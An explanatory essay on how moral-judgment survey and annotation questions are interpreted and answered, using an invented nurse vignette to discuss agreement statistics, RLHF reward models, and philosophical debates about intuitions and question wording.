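# What Moral Judgment Questions Measure in Surveys and AI Annotation

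## From a moral question to a recorded answer

Opinion surveys, psychology experiments and AI training projects record people's answers to moral questions. The respondent typically reads a vignette, which is a short written case, and picks an option such as "wrong" or "not wrong". Psychologists usually take the answer as the person's moral judgment. AI developers take it as a label, an answer they can use to train or test a system, and call the respondent an annotator. People may tick "wrong" because they hold a settled view, but they also do so because the case shocked them, because they expect others to disapprove, because the instructions contain a rule against the act, or because the form required an answer. The reason depends a good deal on the elicitation, which is the whole procedure for getting the judgment: case, instructions, question, answer options, setting and pay.

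Researchers have also used the term "moral judgment" loosely. Malle's (2021) review of the psychology, *Moral Judgments*, lists studies that used the term for questions about how "bad" an act was, whether it was "wrong", "permissible" or "appropriate", and how much blame the agent deserved. Malle argues that these questions call for different judgments, which draw on different information. For example, people can blame someone for an accident, but they almost always reserve "morally wrong" for things done on purpose.

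### One case, six questions

A nurse falsely tells a dying patient that an estranged son is on the way. A researcher could put at least six questions to someone who has just read that sentence:

1. What is your first reaction?
2. Having thought it over, is it wrong?
3. Would most people call it wrong?
4. Does it break this written honesty policy?
5. Would you do it?
6. Which of two chatbot replies about it do you prefer?

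Suppose the respondent is a retired schoolteacher. Her first reaction is that the nurse was kind. After some thought she decides that the lie was wrong, because the patient might have spent his last hours writing to his son instead of waiting for him. She expects most people to forgive it. The policy forbids staff to tell patients anything they know to be false, so she concludes that the nurse broke it. She would probably tell the same lie herself with the man looking at her. Of the two chatbot replies, she prefers the one that defends the nurse, since it is gentler and better written, although she disagrees with its conclusion.

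Her answers do not contradict one another, because they concern different things: an act, other people's opinions, a document, her own likely conduct, and two pieces of prose. Her first reaction and her verdict come closest to a contradiction, since they point opposite ways on the same act. But a case can strike someone as fine without the person believing that it is fine, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Philosophers dispute whether survey answers ever report such impressions. Her prediction that she would lie may show weakness or pity, but she can make it and still believe the lie is wrong.

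Real respondents also give different answers to some of these questions. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, discuss an experiment on dilemmas like pushing a stranger into the path of a runaway trolley to save five others. Of the participants, 69% judged such acts wrong, so 31% apparently found them permissible, but only 8% said they would do them. Kahane and Shackel point out that people who say what they would do are making a prediction. A squeamish person may think pushing is right and still expect to freeze. We cannot tell from the figures whether a participant reasoned this way or thought pushing was permissible but optional.

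Other comparisons of the two questions have had more mixed results. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…" about 24 dilemmas. A close relationship to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable, while the number of people who would benefit affected neither. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, direct comparisons have produced conflicting results about the overall effect of switching questions. A more detailed analysis found a steadier pattern, in which people gave moral norms more weight when they judged an act and leaned more towards doing nothing when they said what they would do.

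In *Lying to patients*, nurses and nursing students read a truthful and a deceptive vignette, something close to the invented case. Most rated the deception unethical, unacceptable and a violation of the American Nurses Association's code. The majority answer was the same for all three questions, as one would expect when a profession's members share its code. Some participants nevertheless thought deception was warranted in some cases. Anyone who thinks so but accepts that the code forbids it would have to answer the questions about the code and about acceptability differently.

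### The stages of answering

The standard account of how people answer such questions comes from survey research. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages: respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and report it. Factors other than the person's moral view can affect the answer at every stage.

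Respondents first have to interpret the question, and they do not always read it as the researcher intended. If they are asked "Is it wrong?" about a nurse who lied to a patient, they could take the question to be about whether lying to patients is wrong in general, whether this nurse acted wrongly, or whether she deserves blame. Kahane and Shackel observe that "appropriate" leaves open whether an act is merely allowed or required. When a question fits the case badly, people may answer a different one that fits better. Malle gives the example of a study in which psychopaths and a comparison group rated events from "permissible" to "forbidden". A quarter of the events contained accidents, and the groups differed only on those. It is hard to say what it would mean to forbid an accident, and Malle suspects that the comparison group used the scale to rate blame instead.

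Respondents who know nothing about an issue may infer what it means from the context. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% said they did not know. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured it, presumably because they took it for an anti-inflation measure.

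When people think about honesty and dying, they recall only a small sample of the considerations they hold, and that sample over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. One reader of the nurse case thinks of the patient's fear, another of the son, another of a parent's last week in hospital. Ease of recall depends on factors such as how recently a person used an idea, which may not reflect how much the idea matters to them. So a person whose attitude is stable can still give different answers at different times.

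Forming the judgment is sometimes trivial, because a person who believes that one must never lie to a patient can answer directly from that rule. More often the respondent has to decide which answer each consideration supports, give it a weight and combine them all, perhaps by something like averaging. Schwarz, in *Measurement*, holds that people asked for an opinion can rarely retrieve a ready-made one and must form it on the spot. Respondents may also stop thinking early. Asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to get, a respondent who happens to think first about "easier" may find one good reason for it and never consider the alternative. Survey researchers call settling for a good enough answer satisficing, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) applies the idea to the people who label AI training data.

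Reporting has two parts, mapping the judgment onto the available answers and editing the result. The schoolteacher's view is roughly "wrong, but I would forgive it", and on a form with two boxes she has to drop half of that. She may then change her answer to match an earlier one or to avoid looking callous. The wish to look good is called social desirability. Tourangeau and Rasinski say the final response may be a compromise between the respondent's judgment and the pressure to be consistent or socially acceptable.

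The scheme is more useful for identifying where problems can arise than for describing the order in which people reach an answer. Researchers have produced little direct evidence that respondents go through the stages in sequence, and someone who already has a firm answer skips most of them.

### What may stand behind an answer

The following states can each produce a tick in the same box.

| State | Definition | In the nurse case |
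|---|---|---|
| Seeming | The case strikes someone as wrong or permissible, whether or not the person ends up believing it | The lie strikes the reader as kind |
| Considered verdict | The belief a person settles on after weighing the case | "It was wrong, because he might have written to his son" |
| Second-order belief | A belief about what other people believe or would answer | "Most people would forgive it" |
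| Rule application | A finding that a case falls under a supplied standard, or does not | "The policy forbids false statements, and this was one" |
| Intention to act | What a person plans or expects to do | "I would probably say it too" |
| Preference between texts | A liking for one text over another, on whatever grounds | "The second reply is gentler" |
| Constructed preference | A preference put together while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient | The reader favours the lie because the question mentioned the patient's fear |
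| Non-attitude | An answer from someone who holds no view on the question | The reader ticks a box to reach the next page |

Some entries in the table, such as a second-order belief and a considered verdict, differ in what they are about. "Constructed preference" instead describes how an answer was formed, so it can overlap with other entries. For example, the schoolteacher may well have formed her verdict on the spot, having never thought about deathbed lies before. Speed is also an imperfect way to distinguish a seeming from a verdict. Malle estimates that people can make even blame judgments, which take intention and preventability into account, in about 1.6 seconds. A quick answer may therefore involve a fair amount of thought, although 1.6 seconds is too short for the weighing that the schoolteacher did.

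Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the last two entries to AI training data. They argue that a constructed preference still carries some information, because it shows which considerations a person weighs when a particular framing brings them up, while a non-attitude carries none. Their starkest example is an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They expect a genuine preference to stay stable over time, survive rewording, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

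Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that those tests cannot detect a consistent misreading. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check while rating something the researcher did not ask about. Likewise, a person who takes "wrong" to mean "most people would object" can give the same answer every month, and each answer will be a sincere second-order belief (a belief about what others think) recorded as a personal judgment.

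### From several answers to one label

AI projects often collect several answers per item and reduce them to one, most often by majority vote. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), three social-science researchers independently marked the stance of 644 dialogue segments as positive, neutral or negative. Two matching answers set the label, and a senior expert decided the three-way splits. *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) also accepted any label that two of three annotators shared, but discarded a sample if all three disagreed on any one dimension. With only two options, three annotators always produce a majority. If two of them call the nurse's lie wrong and one does not, the label is "wrong", the same as after a unanimous vote. Averaging keeps more of the disagreement. If "wrong" counts as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, the item scores 0.67.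 Neither method records why the annotators split, so a moral disagreement and a misreading of the question look the same in the data.

To measure how far annotators agree, researchers need more than the percentage of matching answers, because some answers would match by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are more than two annotators. An invented set of five cases, each with three annotators, shows how it works.

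| Case | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Agreeing pairs, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse lies about the son | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk short-changes a blind customer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Driver leaves after hitting a cyclist | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Worried friend reads a diary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbour declines an invitation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 11 |

Three annotators form three pairs. On the nurse case only one pair agrees, the two who answered "wrong". Over all five cases 11 of 15 pairs agree, so observed agreement is 11/15, or 0.733. For chance agreement, take the overall shares of the answers: 9 of 15 were "wrong" (0.6) and 6 of 15 "not wrong" (0.4). Two people who answered at random in those proportions would both pick "wrong" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both pick "not wrong" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 together. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond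 chance that the annotators actually reached:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AlignSurvey* used a minimum of 0.60, which these annotators would miss, though five cases are far too few to conclude anything about real people. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Annotators would then agree on 90.5% of items by chance alone, so 90% agreement looks high but is worse than chance.

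They also warn that good agreement cannot establish validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, if all three annotators assigned moral labels by reporting what they thought most people would say, kappa could be close to 1 even though the researcher wanted their own judgments and got none.

### From labels to a trained model

A developer can train a model to predict the labels, so that it learns to give "wrong" a high probability for the nurse case. Chatbot developers more often use comparisons, as in the sixth question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training, which means training a language model on people's choices or ratings among its responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model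 that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies get high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check. A program can't check whether the nurse did wrong, so training on moral replies relies on somebody's preferences or on written principles.

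The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank one reply about the nurse above another, even when both are bad, without any score marking where a reply becomes morally acceptable.

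Ghafouri and colleagues say that developers who treat the result as human values assume that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators recovers the true signal where they differ. They think these assumptions are reasonable for many tasks with a clear difference in quality, but less so for contested moral ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and notes that a labeler may reward a confident reply that is wrong. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators' reading and found that they re-read a response in about half of all trials but rarely went back to the prompt. An annotator who reads the nurse case this way is mostly comparing two responses about the lie.

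Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), states more generally that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using. Suppose two of three annotators prefer the reply that defends the nurse. The score gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The gap is the same whether those two annotators think the lie was justified or, like the schoolteacher, think it was wrong and simply liked the gentler prose.

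## Arguments over whether an answer reports an intuition

Philosophers often test a theory with a thought experiment, which is an imagined case, and report the result as what "we would say" about it. In the early 2000s some philosophers, known as experimental philosophers, took the "we" literally and began surveying the public about these cases. A dispute soon followed over what the answers showed. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen note in *Experimental Philosophy* that experimentalists have often aimed to study intuitions, which are roughly states in which something seems true to a person, usually through laypeople's judgments.

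The inference from a survey to an intuition has three lines:

1. Most respondents said X about the case.
2. What people say about a case expresses their intuition about it.
3. So most respondents have the intuition that X.

Nichols (2002) described to undergraduates a psychopath named John who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. This seems to count against moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If motivation were part of the ordinary concept of a moral judgment, the students should have denied that John understands. But their answers are evidence about their concept only if line 2 is true.

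### What competent speakers would say

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, attacks line 2 by asking what philosophers mean when they write "we would say". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "We would say X" means that competent users of the concept would say X if they considered the case in suitable conditions and only the meaning of the words influenced their answer.
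2. A survey records what people say whether or not they meet those conditions.
3. Researchers cannot find out who meets them without taking a stand on the correct use of the concept and talking the case through with respondents.
4. So a survey alone can neither support nor undermine the philosopher's claim.

Kauppinen explains the point about competence with an example from Kripke. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by "+" and would accept correction, so we can't work out what they mean just by listing the sums they produce. Similarly, people may apply "knows" or "wrong" to a case in a way they would retract by their own standards. Researchers can try to screen such people out. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, for example, used a control question to exclude respondents who took knowledge to be a feeling of certainty. Kauppinen approves,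 but observes that the researchers must already have decided that this was not the concept they were studying, and that they could not have learned this from a survey.

Suitable conditions include time, attention and reasonable calm. People who are upset may blame someone they would later admit was not to blame. On the influence of meaning, Kauppinen recalls Ryle's view that we call actions "voluntary" only when they seem to be someone's fault. Saying that you ate lunch voluntarily is true, but it sounds odd because people don't usually mention what nobody doubts. A respondent might likewise refuse to call the nurse's lie to the dying patient "wrong" because saying so sounds like a call to discipline her. Kauppinen thinks this last difficulty is practical rather than one of principle, and Cullen later ran experiments on it.

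Answers that pass all three tests express what Kauppinen calls robust intuitions, and the rest express surface intuitions. A robust intuition may take hard thinking, so it is closer to a considered verdict than to a seeming. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, replies that slow thinking has its own biases and that irrelevant factors turn out to influence reflective people too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks reflection removes bias, but it doesn't address the point about competence.

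I think that point has less force against most moral surveys than against Nichols's, because Kauppinen is defending claims about concepts.

The question there was whether "understands that it is morally wrong" applies to a psychopath. A researcher who asks about the nurse usually wants to know what people think of the lie, and can learn that without first deciding which answer is correct. The researcher still needs to know that respondents were paying attention and took "wrong" to mean morally wrong rather than illegal.

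### Answers that come from somewhere else

Other critics doubt that a survey answer need express any intuition at all. Horvath traces this objection to Bengson (2013) and Ludwig (2007). In Bengson's version, an answer counts only if it reflects how things seem to the person on considering the case. The argument needs few premises:

1. To have the intuition that X is for X to seem true.
2. People can answer X although X does not seem true to them.
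3. A questionnaire records the answer and nothing about where it came from.
4. So the answer alone does not show that the person has the intuition.

The nurse's lie illustrates premise 2. Respondents may call it wrong because they remember a lecture on medical ethics, derived the answer from a rule about honesty, or guessed, even if it does not seem wrong to them.

Ludwig, in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, contrasts the traditional, first-person way of running a thought experiment, in which thinkers try the case on themselves, with a third-person way, in which a researcher studies a group's concepts as an anthropologist would. According to Horvath, Ludwig suggests that a judgment rests on a genuine intuition only if it expresses nothing but the person's competence with the concepts involved. A researcher using the third-person approach has to start from what people say, which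 can express more than that competence.

Answers also need interpreting, because respondents fill in details that a vignette leaves out. One respondent may imagine that the nurse's patient has an hour to live, and another that he has a week. If the first answers "not wrong" and the second "wrong", they have judged different cases and may not disagree. Sosa has suggested that some apparent disagreements arise because respondents have different concepts. Horvath finds this implausible for people who differ over only a few cases, since some of them could be misapplying a concept they all share.

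Kauppinen's and Bengson's objections require opposite changes to a survey. Discussing a case for an hour would bring respondents closer to a robust intuition, but their answers would then be a worse guide to how the case struck them. Anyone who wants to fix a moral survey therefore has to decide whether it should measure robust intuitions or how cases strike respondents.

### The experimentalists' replies

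One reply is that philosophers are in the same position. Horvath argues that people can rarely tell by introspection whether they are reporting a genuine intuition or merely giving an answer, so it is equally unclear whether philosophers rely on genuine intuitions when they consider their own cases. Philosophers' answers also don't seem especially free of other influences. Löhr (2019) asked professional philosophers about several versions of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and 29% of them answered inconsistently. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) found that specialists in moral philosophy were also susceptible to well-known framing effects, though not in every case they tested.

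This reply works against philosophers who want to dismiss surveys while trusting their own judgments, but it does not support line 2 of the original inference. If neither philosophers nor the public can tell their intuitions from their other answers, a researcher who wants to know whether a survey answer reports an intuition is worse off than before.

Experimentalists can also ask critics to show that the other sources actually affected the answers. Guessing, for instance, is a poor explanation of Nichols's result, because random guesses pull a result towards 50% and would have made the majority smaller. Suppose a fifth of the students had guessed at random. Half of them, or 10% of the sample, would have said yes. The rest of the 85% who said yes, or 75% of the sample, would have to come from the 80% who did not guess, so about 94% of the non-guessers (75/80) would have said yes.

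The same reasoning applies to a pair of vignettes by Knobe, which Kauppinen also discusses. The chairman of a company approves a profitable programme, saying that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. Equal amounts of guessing in the two groups would only shrink that difference. To explain it away, a critic needs a factor that affects the two vignettes differently. One specific, testable hypothesis is that respondents avoid saying the chairman harmed the environment unintentionally because it would sound like an excuse.

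Finally, experimentalists can use a less demanding definition of intuition. *The Challenge of Sticking with Intuitions through Thick and Thin* describes "thin" conceptions, on which an intuition is just an ordinary kind of mental state. If any spontaneous judgment about a case counts as an intuition, inferring intuitions from answers becomes much safer. But the conclusion is also weaker, because it covers only what people judged and leaves open whether anything struck them that way.

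### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Both sides so far assume that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, but Cappelen denies this in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* and complains that nobody has made a detailed case for it. Cappelen remarks that if someone claimed philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, we would want to see evidence before discussing whether the carrots did any harm.

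Cappelen's own evidence comes from reading the texts. His *X-Phi without Intuitions?* discusses a case by the epistemologist Stewart Cohen, in which a passenger, Smith, reads in his itinerary that a flight stops in Chicago and says he knows that it does. Mary and John, who have a very important meeting there, worry about misprints and agree that Smith doesn't really know. Cohen reasons about the case rather than simply announcing a verdict. He points out that if Smith knows, then Mary and John ought to be able to say "we know the plane stops in Chicago but still, we need to check", which is hard to make sense of. He then considers other options. Cappelen concludes that anyone who wants to challenge such a verdict has to engage with the reasons for it, which a survey that collects only verdicts does not do.

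One objection is that reasons have premises, which intuition may support. Horvath answers that the verdict about the case would still not rest directly on an intuition. He also concedes some exceptions, including Frances Kamm, who openly relies on intuitions in moral philosophy. Cappelen's thesis may therefore be weakest in ethics, although a few exceptions do not establish how common it is for ethicists to rely on intuitions.

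Survey respondents haven't thought about their answers for years, as Cohen did about the airport, but some of them have reasons too. The schoolteacher's reason was that the patient might have written to his son. If she learned that he was too ill to write, she might change her mind. Someone who simply recoils from lying to the dying would have ticked the same box but would not change their mind on learning this. Respondents who can't give a reason are not necessarily reporting an intuition, either. Cappelen points out that people know a great deal that they cannot readily put into words, such as how names work, and their judgments may draw on that knowledge.

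### Two intuitions in one person

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that when a sample splits evenly on a long-disputed philosophical question, most people in it have intuitions on both sides, rather than half having one intuition and half the other. On this view, a forced choice records how each person settled the conflict.

Knobe starts from existing psychological theories. For sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push one person into a trolley's path to save five, Cushman has proposed that people evaluate the act in two ways. They value the consequences they predict, which favours pushing, and they also attach a value directly to the kind of act, which counts against it. If both processes run to completion, the person has both intuitions. One could add a mechanism that stops the slower process once the faster one finishes, but Knobe considers that ad hoc, and it would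 defeat the purpose of having two ways to evaluate actions. If the person does have both intuitions, a separate process has to select the answer, and a theory of where the intuitions come from may not explain that process.

The evidence comes from studies that other researchers designed for different purposes. Knobe's main example concerns rules. A town with a loud-party problem forbids making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person, and a woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She violates the text of the rule but not its purpose. Flanagan and colleagues (2023) gave each participant two cases like this and two in which someone obeys the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. People who always went by the text would find violations only in the first two cases, and people who always went by the purpose would find them only in the other two. Most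 participants gave a mixture of answers that fit neither pattern.

The mixed answers are good evidence that people don't divide into two fixed camps, but weaker evidence that anyone feels two pulls at once. Knobe mentions that a person may instead have a single intuition on each occasion, with a probability of, say, 0.65 that it follows the text. If the four answers were independent, such a person would go by the text every time with probability 0.65⁴, or about 0.18, and by the purpose every time with probability 0.35⁴, or about 0.02. About 80% of such people would therefore give mixed answers without ever feeling conflicted about a case. Knobe knows of no research that develops this alternative, but the mixed answers alone can't exclude it.

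Separate ratings come closer to testing the hypothesis. Studies of free will often make people choose between compatibilism, which holds that we can be free even if earlier causes determine everything we do, and incompatibilism, which denies this. Deery and colleagues instead asked people how much they agreed with each of a long list of statements. Four expressed the idea that deciding on the basis of your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions. Four others expressed the opposing idea that you must also have had the final say about what those values were. Most people agreed with both sets, and those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other.

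A general tendency to agree with statements would produce the same correlation, so the result may exaggerate the conflict. It could also understate the conflict if participants noticed the contradiction and made their ratings consistent. Knobe finds each statement intuitive, but expects that he would have done this as a participant.

Dranseika (2024) let people report the conflict directly. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, and someone later builds a second ship from the old planks. The question is which ship is the original. Rose and colleagues had given a rowboat version to 25 samples in 22 countries and made people choose one boat. In 13 of the samples, between 60% and 70% chose the boat with the new parts. Dranseika added the options "both" and "neither", and most participants chose "both".

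Choosing "both" meant agreeing that it "makes sense to say" each ship is Theseus, while choosing one ship meant agreeing that it "only makes sense" to say so of that ship. People who firmly favour the repaired ship, but understand why others don't, could reasonably pick "both". One participant wrote of being able to "totally see both points of view", which could mean feeling drawn to both answers or being fair-minded. Others may have thought that both answers are true in different senses. Almeida and colleagues found something similar for rules, where people tended to agree that an agent violated the rule "in a narrow sense" but also that the agent "did not truly violate" it.

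Knobe calls the evidence moderate and limits the claim to questions that philosophers have long disputed, which excludes questions such as whether torturing innocent children is wrong. Few of the studies concern morality, and for sacrificial dilemmas the support comes mainly from existing theories of how people judge them, not from studies that offered a "both" option. Knobe also expects exceptions. When Protzko and colleagues asked whether a person's obligations follow the body or the brain after a brain swap, less educated participants leaned more towards the body. Some of them may have known too little about the brain to have the competing intuition.

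### What a 50/50 split can mean

The nurse's lie sets a rule about honesty against the good that the lie does, which is close enough to one of Knobe's long-running disputes for the hypothesis to be plausible there. It is much less plausible for a clerk who short-changes a blind customer. Suppose, then, that 100 people judge the nurse and 50 answer "wrong". Let *w* be the share who feel only that the lie was wrong, *c* the share who feel both pulls, and *q* the share of the conflicted who end up answering "wrong". If everyone feels at least one pull and nobody answers against a single clear intuition, then

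share answering "wrong" = *w* + *q* × *c*

One observed percentage cannot fix three unknowns. Each of these invented populations would split evenly:

| Population | Feel only "wrong" | Feel only "not wrong" | Feel both | Conflicted who answer "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Everyone torn | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Some of each | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Lopsided | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 80% |

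In the lopsided population, nobody finds the lie simply wrong, yet half the sample calls it wrong. Asking separately whether the lie seems wrong and whether it seems permissible would help to tell the populations apart. Nobody should say yes to both questions in the population with two camps, while everybody should in the population where everyone is torn, unless people make their answers consistent, as Knobe expects he would.

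The same doubt applies to differences between groups. If everyone is torn, a group that answers "wrong" 60% of the time may feel the same conflict as a group that does so 50% of the time, but resolve it differently. For example, men are more likely than women to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and Knobe thinks the natural explanation is that men handle the conflict differently, not that they lack the intuition against doing harm.

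Knobe concludes that such percentages will generally have little philosophical significance. Philosophers who already feel both pulls learn only that other people chose one side or the other after a few seconds' thought. Pollsters may have more use for the percentages, because they may want to know how people choose when they have to. For AI developers, the usefulness depends on what a model is supposed to learn from the label. An average of 0.5 could come from two opposing camps or from 100 people who are each torn. If a chatbot said that people are divided over the nurse's lie, it would be accurate in the first case but misleading in the second.

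## Experiments that change the wording or the answer options

Someone who is torn over the nurse's lie may answer "wrong" to one version of the question and "not wrong" to another. Researchers can test for this by keeping the case the same and changing the question's wording or the answer options. If the answers change, the case alone did not determine them.

### Four adjectives and an adverb

Psychologists want to compare studies that used different words, so they have reason to hope that the choice of word makes little difference. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) tested this on 740 adults in the United States. Each read 15 vignettes about trolleys, lies, drunk driving, taboo sex, sloppy eating and other topics, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong". Some participants saw "wrong" every time, while others saw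 "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". About half saw the adjective with "morally" in front of it.

Average ratings ran from 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.80 for "inappropriate" down to 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. The choice of adjective accounted for roughly 1.9% of the variation in ratings, and the adverb for roughly 0.8% (generalised eta squared).

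The adjective clearly affected ratings on its own in only two of the six groups of vignettes, the victimless taboo acts and the disgusting eating habits. In the trolley cases it mattered only in combination with the order of the cases, and it made no detectable difference to ratings of lies. It never moved a group's average across the midpoint. For example, participants rated the taboo acts as less blameworthy (5.60) than wrong (6.17), but both averages are on the disapproving side. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that the effects were small and that researchers can legitimately compare studies with different wordings.

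That conclusion is safer for averages on a nine-point scale than for labels. If a change of wording lowers everyone's rating of the nurse by a third of a point, the average falls by only that amount. But if many readers are close to the midpoint, the same change on a two-option form could switch the answers of all those who were only just on the "wrong" side. Participants also saw a single wording throughout, so nothing prompted them to think about how "wrong" differs from "blameworthy".

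### Legal status and the word "should"

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had each of 660 participants judge three versions of a sacrificial dilemma using all the terms. In one version the act was legal, in another it carried a four-year jail sentence, and the third did not mention the law. The method section lists six terms (seven according to the abstract): wrongness, blame, impermissibility, unacceptability, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation.

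The act's legal status affected ratings much more than the wording did. Mean condemnation was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the vignette didn't mention the law and 4.37 when the act was illegal. In a model of the ratings, adding legal status improved the fit far more than adding the term did. In a second analysis, which grouped the ratings by dilemma, adding the term alone did not significantly improve the fit.

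Legal status had its largest effect on "impermissible" (eta squared 0.031, against 0.015 to 0.018 for the other terms). This makes sense, because people speak of what the law permits as well as what morality permits. An annotator asked whether the nurse's lie was "impermissible" could easily start thinking about the nurse's licence. But the interaction between term and legal status was not significant in the analysis by dilemma, so the difference between terms may depend on which dilemmas the researchers used.

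Participants also judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked whether the agent *should* make it, or whether it was the best action, than when the question used any other term. (Malle summarises the study as finding no differences in mean ratings, but the paper reports these differences.) Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal attribute this harshness to concern for reputation. They reason that "should" and "best" draw attention to the calculation behind the act, and that people who endorse such calculations seem cold to others, so participants condemn the act to protect their image. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary who would see the answers or measure how much participants cared about their image.

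A simpler explanation is that "should" sets a higher bar. If I think the agent may sacrifice one person but doesn't have to, I can deny both that the agent should do it and that doing it is wrong. In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya describe an experiment by Dahl and colleagues that helps to separate the two explanations. Participants read about someone deciding whether to help another person. When helping would burden the helper and do little good, or when the two people had no relationship, 48% answered that the person should not help but that it would be okay to help. One such case involved a person on crutches and someone who had fallen over. It is hard to see how advising against help would protect participants from seeming cold, yet they still answered more negatively when asked about "should" than when asked about "okay".

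The comparison weakens the reputation explanation but doesn't refute it, because Dahl's participants may have meant only that helping on crutches is unwise. Neither explanation fits a trolley experiment by Gold and colleagues, cited by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, in which more people thought that the agent should divert the trolley than thought that diverting it was permissible. If "should" always set a higher bar, or always made people more anxious about their image, we would expect fewer people to endorse "should" than "permissible".

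### Why wrongness, permissibility and blame differ

Malle sorts moral judgments into four classes, according to the information that each one draws on. Applied to the nurse, they look like this:

| Class | A question about the nurse | What the respondent has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Was it bad? | What happened and how it turned out |
| Norm judgment | May a nurse tell a patient this? | The kind of action, usually before anyone does it |
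| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong of her? | The action, whether she meant it, and her reasons |
| Blame | How much blame does she deserve? | All of this, plus what she caused and what she could have prevented |

Reasons matter to wrongness because they can justify an act that is normally forbidden. In Malle's example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. What the agent could have prevented matters to blame because people also blame one another for accidents. A nurse who believed the son was coming because she had misheard a phone message might deserve some blame if she could easily have checked.

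Malle and colleagues found signs of this difference in a trolley case. They asked some participants whether it was permissible to switch the trolley, which would save several people and let one die, and 65% said it was. If "morally wrong" meant the same as "not permissible", about 35% should have called switching wrong. But among other participants, who were told that the agent had switched the trolley, 49% called it wrong. Participants who judged permissibility mostly explained their answers by citing good or bad consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more to norms and to the agent's state of mind.

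The timing of the question also differed between the two groups. One group considered an act that the agent had not yet performed, and the other considered a decision that the agent had already made. Malle regards this timing as part of the difference between the two judgments, because people usually ask about permission in advance and about wrongness afterwards. That may be right, but the comparison does not show how much of the gap would remain if both questions came at the same point in the story.

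Malle suggests two reasons why O'Hara and colleagues found such similar ratings. The first also concerns timing. All their vignettes described completed acts, so participants may have read "forbidden" as another way of asking about wrongness. The second is the use of rating scales. People normally treat an act as either permitted or not, but a scale may push them towards judging something that comes in degrees, such as badness.

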